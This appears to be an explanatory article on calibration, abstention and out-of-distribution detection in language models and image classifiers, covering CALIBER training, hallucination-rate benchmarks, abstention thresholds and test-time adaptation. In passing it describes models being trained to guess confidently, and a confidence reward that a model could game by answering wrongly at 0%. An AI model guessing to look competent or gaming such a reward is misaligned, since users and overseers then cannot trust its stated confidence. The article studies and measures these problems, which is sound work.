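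The best models were underconfident on the unknowable questions, although overconfidence was expected. They tended to give a confidence of 25% but were right considerably more often than that, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on these questions, though it was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word lookup.

So models may be able to recognise a question that nobody could answer from text. That is probably easier than recognising a gap in their own knowledge, because the wording of the kiosk question shows that text can't answer it. A model asked for a word in a novel can't tell from the wording whether it has memorised that word. With only 50 questions, though, an accuracy of 25% has a standard error of about 6 points.

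### Trained on mathematics, tested elsewhere

Developers can train a model to state better probabilities. CALIBER, a method from Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, asks for one probability before the model starts reasoning and another after it has answered. The model attempts each training problem several times. If s is the share of correct attempts, and c is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the two rewards are

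1 − (p_before − s)² and 1 − (p_after − c)².

The first number should predict how often the model solves this problem, and the second should predict whether this particular answer is right. The model also needs a reward for correct answers, because otherwise it could get full marks by answering wrongly and stating 0%.

Finlay and colleagues trained two models on 30,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on new mathematics problems, on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. "Out-of-distribution" here means unlike the mathematics problems, since the original training text may well have covered the other subjects. The table gives the ECE of the second probability for the larger, 30-billion-parameter model. For comparison, it includes the model before this training and a version rewarded only for correct answers and the required format.

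| Test set | ECE before training | ECE, correctness reward only | ECE, CALIBER | Accuracy, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.7% | 16.2% | 2.2% | 81.7% |
| GPQA | 24.8% | 40.0% | 2.5% | 58.0% |
| TriviaQA | 29.8% | 41.8% | 11.1% | 57.0% |
| SimpleQA | 88.7% | 94.2% | 39.9% | 4.9% |

Much of the improvement carried over to the other subjects. But on SimpleQA, if the whole gap between confidence and accuracy is overconfidence, the trained model was still about 45% confident when it was right only 5% of the time. Its accuracy was 77 points lower than on mathematics, but its confidence dropped only about half as much.

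A model's confidence can have a low ECE and still be of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, the smaller model had an ECE of 9.3% after training, but its confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 58.5% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.246, and stating its average accuracy of 38.2% for every question would have scored slightly better, at 0.236. The larger model's confidence was more informative, and was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73.1% of the time.

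Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, training the first number on single answers and the second on success rates. For the smaller model, the swap left ECE almost unchanged on mathematics (2.4% instead of 2.8%) but raised it from 29.6% to 52.9% on SimpleQA. As with image classifiers, two versions that look equally calibrated on familiar data can differ greatly on other data.

### What later training does to confidence

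The comparison model in the table became more overconfident on every test set. Adding its accuracy to its ECE suggests that its average stated confidence was above 99% on all four, including the set where it was right one time in twenty. Its reward didn't depend on its stated confidence, but the training reinforced everything in a successful attempt, including the confidence. Successful attempts already tended to have slightly higher confidence, which may have started the increase.

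Token probabilities have a related problem. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly or a program marks as correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but that instruction training and training on human ratings worsen calibration even when accuracy improves.

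A simple case shows why. Suppose that answer A is right for 70% of a group of questions the model can't tell apart, and B for the other 30%. If the model gives A the probability q, its average pretraining loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.7. Under a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. Training on that reward therefore pushes the model to answer A every time. This is the best policy for scoring points, but it raises the token probability to 100% and makes all the samples agree, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

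The conversational format also distorts confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it comes from a user.

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily harm calibration. The reasoning models did well on LifeEval, and GPT-5's Brier score on ConfidenceBench was worse at low effort (0.141) than at the standard setting (0.117) or high effort (0.121). Commercial developers may also reward more than correctness. Outsiders can't easily check, because the public reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined, covering nine recent model families, contained no calibration results.

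### How often models guess

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), measures whether models do this when they lack a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

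The rates vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning. The firm's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A low rate does not necessarily mean that a model knows more, since a program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest of these four rates, yet only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%.

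The rate also doesn't show how far to trust the answers a model gives. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 20 of the other 40, a rate of 50%. Another answers 10 correctly and guesses wrongly on 9 of the other 90, a rate of 10%. The second model has the lower rate, but only 53% of the answers it gives are right, compared with 75% for the first.

Teaching a model to say "I don't know" may also make it withhold facts it has learned, as Hu and colleagues note, so the rate should be read together with accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. If the newer model had just abstained more often at random, it would have lost correct answers too. However, it may know more facts than its predecessor, which could hide some of that loss.

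### Scoring that rewards guesses

Most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so a developer who wants a high score should train the model to answer everything. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute this argument to Kalai and colleagues, who in 2025 proposed penalizing confident errors more than admissions of ignorance. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

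Some scoring has changed in this direction. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's overall index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, gets half of the rest wrong and declines the others, one more guess raises its index only if the guess has more than about a 77% chance of being right. For a model that answers 20% correctly and splits the rest the same way, the threshold is about 48%. The index discourages guessing more in more accurate models because they miss fewer questions, so each error raises their hallucination rate more.

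### What carries over from image classifiers

The two-world argument applies to language models without change, because the training text could be the same whatever the colour of the Madrid kiosk.

Labelled data can be used to correct a language model's confidence, much as it is for image models. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, Yang and colleagues fitted a rising curve from stated confidence to the observed success rate, which lowered the Brier score from 0.467 to 0.027. But the correction needs labelled questions of the same kind, and for the reason given above, most of the gain may come from learning how rarely the model is right.

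Language models also bring new difficulties. A classifier has a fixed list of labels and gives the same output each time, whereas a language model can word one answer in many ways and vary it from run to run. Its later training can also make probabilities less accurate when they were fairly accurate after pretraining. But a question can contain reasons for doubt that a photograph lacks, such as a date after the end of the training text or a request for something nobody would have written down, and a model can learn to recognise them.

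Questions about obscure facts contain no such clue. A question about a little-known scientist's birthplace has the same form as one about Einstein's, so it resembles a near-OOD image more than a far-OOD one. That may be why CALIBER's largest remaining calibration errors were on SimpleQA.

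## What should a system do with unfamiliar inputs?

A system can answer an unfamiliar input, decline it or pass it to a person, and the right choice depends on how the input differs from the training data. A doctor would usually still want a reading of a slightly blurred chest X-ray, because the blur doesn't change the diagnosis. A network that sorts chest X-rays into "healthy" and "pneumonia" shouldn't label a picture of a knee, because neither label applies.

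Li and colleagues argue that developers must choose deliberately between answering well despite a shift and detecting it, because measures that help with one can harm the other. For example, training on outliers reduced accuracy on distorted images.

### Why robust networks are poor at reporting blur

Engineers build image networks to give similar outputs when an image changes in ways that don't affect its label. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so a cat on the left of a picture gives much the same result as a cat on the right. Engineers also train networks on blurred or recoloured copies of photographs with the original labels, so the networks learn to classify the copies like the originals.

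If a network were perfectly robust to blur, a blurred photograph would have the same features and logits as the sharp one. Any detector that uses only these would give both photographs the same score, and its AUROC for detecting blur would be 0.5. Li and colleagues therefore consider it contradictory to use a network's predictions to signal covariate shift.

Detectors miss small covariate shifts. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested them on a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet. On two collections close to ImageNet, one of them ImageNet-V2, most detectors had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.59. On a larger shift, the best reached 0.85 to 0.87. The low scores matter little if the network still classifies the photographs correctly. The "full-spectrum" tests that *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*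 (2026) describes therefore count shifted images of known classes as familiar, so a detector must accept them and still flag new classes.

A system should flag some covariate shifts. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin beside a lesion, and the ink can mislead a network even though the diagnosis is the same. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that the ink's colour affects whether a detector flags it. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. They suggest this is because colour also varies a lot among familiar images, and the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which familiar features vary widely. A hospital that tests its detector only on red marks would therefore overestimate how well it catches black ones.

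A more accurate network isn't necessarily better at flagging new classes. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Among versions up to the standard one's accuracy of 76.2%, detection tended to improve with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Among more accurate versions, there was almost no relation (−0.08). Some of the training methods that raise accuracy, such as mixup, also narrow the range of the features and logits, so their values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

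### What a flag is worth

Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel and that the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The system then flags 495 familiar inputs by mistake. If it misses novel inputs at the 64.4% rate that Rozumnyi and colleagues measured for the best detector on Fi-ImageNet-1k, it misses 64 of the 100 and flags 36. Only 36 of its 531 flags, or about 7%, are right.

If the system rejects every flagged input, the share of novel inputs among those it answers falls only from 1% to 0.7%. If a person reviews the flagged inputs instead, they find about one novel input in every 15. That effort may be worthwhile for medical scans, but probably not for sorting holiday photographs.

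A better detector would still raise mostly false alarms, because familiar inputs outnumber novel ones by 99 to 1. If half of all inputs were novel, even this detector would be right 88% of the time it flagged an input. When novel inputs are rare, a flag should trigger a response that takes little effort, such as requesting a second photograph.

### When does an answer pay?

A system can also decide whether to answer by weighing the expected reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns nothing. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

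p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

which is positive only when p is above 0.8. More generally, if a right answer earns g and a wrong one costs c, answering pays when p is above c/(g + c). A mistake that costs 99 times what a right answer earns raises the threshold to 99%.

The system has no access to p, so it has to use the network's confidence instead. In the earlier example of the camera with a poor lens, the network was 85% confident on slightly blurred photographs but right on only 75%. If its confidence were accurate, it would gain an average of 0.25 points per answer, but it actually loses 0.25. A cat-and-dog network is always wrong on aeroplanes, so it loses 4 points every time its confidence is above 80%. An underconfident network abstains when it should answer. If it is 78% confident and 88% accurate, it always abstains and forgoes an average of 0.4 points per photograph.

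A system may need one score for deciding when to abstain and another for detecting OOD inputs. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) studied methods that produce several predictions for each input, such as dropout. They show that the best score for abstaining matches how the system's mistakes are counted. If every wrong answer counts equally, this score is one minus the highest average probability. In their tests, disagreement between the predictions worked best for detecting OOD inputs.

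### Making abstention the default

Kang and colleagues found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs often drift towards the best constant guess, and they used this drift to make a network abstain. Their network predicts the reward for choosing each class and for abstaining, using the same reward values of +1, −4 and 0. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions, and the system takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

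A network can be trained to predict the reward for each option, where a correct label earns 1, a wrong label earns −4 and abstaining earns 0. With ten equally common classes, a label chosen without looking at the input is right one time in ten, so the average reward for choosing any given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4), or −3.5. As an input becomes less familiar and the network's predictions approach these averages, abstaining becomes the option with the highest predicted reward, without a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

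Kang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome, Living-17 and Non-living-26. They compared the reward network with an ordinary classifier that always answers and with an "oracle", a classifier whose temperature was fitted on labelled data from the shifted test set. All three earned similar rewards on familiar data. As the shift grew, the reward network abstained more often and increasingly outperformed the ordinary classifier. It earned less than the oracle, but that gap was small compared with its lead over the ordinary classifier.

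The ordinary classifier couldn't abstain, so this comparison doesn't show that training on rewards beats a simple confidence threshold. In principle the two are the same rule, because a class with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of 5p − 4. Any advantage would have to come from the predictions drifting further under reward training. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not better than the best existing ones.

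The default also depends on how common each class is. If nine in ten training photographs show dogs, always answering "dog" earns an average reward of 5 × 0.9 − 4, or 0.5, which is higher than the 0 for abstaining. A network that drifts all the way to its default would label every unfamiliar input a dog. A network may also fail to drift toward its default, as happened on adversarial images.

### A threshold when evidence is missing

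In many systems, the input stays familiar but contains less information, as when a video feed drops frames. Ortiz tested a confidence threshold in this situation in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026). The model Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and reported its confidence in each answer. It normally received 15 to 18 frames per video. Ortiz then reduced this to six, taken from either the whole video or one half of it, and kept the threshold at 0.71.

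| Frames shown | Errors without a threshold | Share answered at 0.71 | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 18, whole video | 23.6% | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 6, whole video | 27.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |
| 6, first half | 25.7% | 52.3% | 8.9% |
| 6, second half | 25.3% | 51.7% | 10.3% |

The model's median confidence was 0.9 whether it received 18 or 6 frames from the whole video. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence doesn't reflect how much evidence it has.

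The error rates don't support such a strong conclusion. The threshold kept errors among the answers near 9% by letting fewer answers through, as a threshold should. Six frames are a third of the pictures, but Ortiz acknowledges that they may contain most of the information. When the frames were cut, accuracy without a threshold fell by only 3.8 points, and average stated confidence fell nearly as much, by 3.2 points.

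Token probabilities provide better evidence for Ortiz's view. Ortiz asked the same questions with a shorter prompt and measured the probability of the chosen letter. Accuracy was 5.1 points lower with frames from only the first half than with the full set, but the average probability was just one point lower.

The steady 9% may also hide differences between types of question. On questions about simple facts, such as what or where something is, the model answered 81 of 100 with either number of frames, but its errors rose from six to 11. On questions about the order of events, its answers fell from 53 to 40 and its errors from nine to three. Chance could explain much of the change because these numbers are small, but anyone who relies on a threshold should still check it separately for each type of question.

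### Judging a whole batch

Sometimes the owner of a system needs to know whether the network is still good enough to use, rather than whether one answer is right. Average thresholded confidence, a method from Garg and colleagues, estimates a network's accuracy on a batch of new, unlabeled inputs in three steps.

1. Measure the network's error rate on held-out labelled data.
2. Find the threshold t for which the share of held-out inputs with confidence below t equals that error rate.
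3. Estimate the error rate on the new batch as the share of its inputs with confidence below t.

Suppose the network gets 100 of 1,000 held-out photographs wrong, and its 100 least confident predictions are those with confidence below 0.7. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 500 of 2,000 new photographs, the estimated error rate is 25%.

The number of photographs below 0.7 can equal the number of errors even if the network got some of those photographs right. Suppose that of the 100 held-out photographs below the threshold, 60 are wrong and 40 are right, while another 40 above it are wrong. The count still matches the 100 errors because the 40 right answers below the threshold offset the 40 wrong ones above it. The method can therefore estimate how many errors a batch contains, even though it can't reliably identify which photographs are wrong. On new data, the estimate is exact if the right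 answers below the threshold and the wrong ones above it are still equal in number, even if both groups have grown.

The next table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy after temperature scaling on held-out data. For comparison, it includes two other estimates, the network's average confidence and how often two separately trained networks agree.

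| Test data | Average confidence | Agreement of two networks | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, distorted | 11.91 | 6.55 | 4.25 |
| ImageNet, distorted | 8.51 | 6.32 | 2.53 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 6.23 | 2.17 |
| Satellite images | 12.84 | 5.74 | 2.70 |
| Living-17, same subtypes | 10.46 | 9.87 | 3.95 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.11 | 23.53 | 14.49 |
| Non-living-26, new subtypes | 29.87 | 29.56 | 20.12 |

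On distorted images, the method was about as accurate as labelling 100 random photographs from the new batch, which would typically be off by 3 or 4 points. It was much worse on new subtypes. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that confidence falls too little on a new kind of dog, since too few photographs then drop below the threshold.

Garg and colleagues also prove that the method works in a simple case. Suppose an animal's ears always show whether it is a cat or a dog, and the background usually matches, with cats on sofas and dogs in gardens. If the network relies partly on the background and more dogs appear on sofas, the estimate stays correct. But if the ears become less distinct, the estimate can be too high.

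Later work has also found that a network trained mostly on healthy patients tends to be overconfident when it answers "healthy" and underconfident when it answers "diseased". If both answers share one threshold, these errors can cancel out on the held-out scans and then reappear at a hospital with more sick patients. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that adjusts confidence separately for each class and combines several confidence scores. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, it cut the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in outlining objects in images. MOVAL can also estimate how many diseased patients the network misses, which matters when disease is so rare that a program that always answers "healthy" would be 99% accurate.

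The accuracy of these estimates depends on the kind of shift. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that average and thresholded confidence assume covariate shift, and that thresholded confidence can still be badly biased if the shift changes how scores relate to errors. A batch of aeroplanes would completely violate the covariate shift assumption. The cat-and-dog network's accuracy on them is zero, but thresholded confidence would estimate it as the share of aeroplanes with confidence above t.

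### Adapting during use

A system can also change the network as new inputs arrive. TENT, a widely used method, adjusts the network's normalisation layers to lower the entropy of its predictions on unlabelled inputs. If the network gives a blurred photograph a 60% chance of showing a dog, the entropy is 0.67, and raising the probability to 95% lowers it to 0.20. This helps if the network already gave the right answer the highest probability.

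*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared TENT with two similar methods on distorted CIFAR-10 photographs. Adaptation raised accuracy on average, and the gain grew sharply with the severity of the distortion. But on a few mild changes in appearance, all three methods did worse than the unadapted network, and TENT did worst. TENT's results also depended on how many photographs it processed at once.

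A network can have low entropy and still be wrong. One that labels every input "dog" with 100% confidence has an entropy of zero, so adaptation can push a network towards giving the same few answers to everything. No such collapse occurred in the CIFAR-10 comparison, but the test may have been too short to show it. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that networks are highly prone to collapse when they adapt for a long time, and that standard tests are unsuitable for measuring this. One of its own tests repeats a sequence of severe distortions 20 times.

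Newer methods are more stable than TENT. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) compared TENT with several of them on distorted ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50. TENT's accuracy averaged 24.1%, with 69.8% on brightened photographs but only 1.5% on foggy ones. The best of the newer methods averaged at least 46.9%. The paper also describes a check for collapse, in which the system stores one example of each class and regularly classifies them all again. In a healthy network, each label should appear about once. If one label makes up a large share of the predictions, the system resets the network.

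Adaptation also interferes with abstention. TENT makes predictions more confident whether or not they are right, so a threshold chosen before adaptation may let through many more wrong answers afterwards. If the network needs 80% confidence to answer, an aeroplane it called a dog with 60% confidence could now exceed that threshold. The owner would have to run the adapted network on the held-out data again to set a new threshold, which would be right only for familiar inputs.

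A separate monitor can catch the worst failures. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) made TENT collapse by setting its learning rate very high. After a few steps, the network gave every image the same label. The monitor, which tracks a lower bound on the error rate, raised an alarm shortly afterwards.
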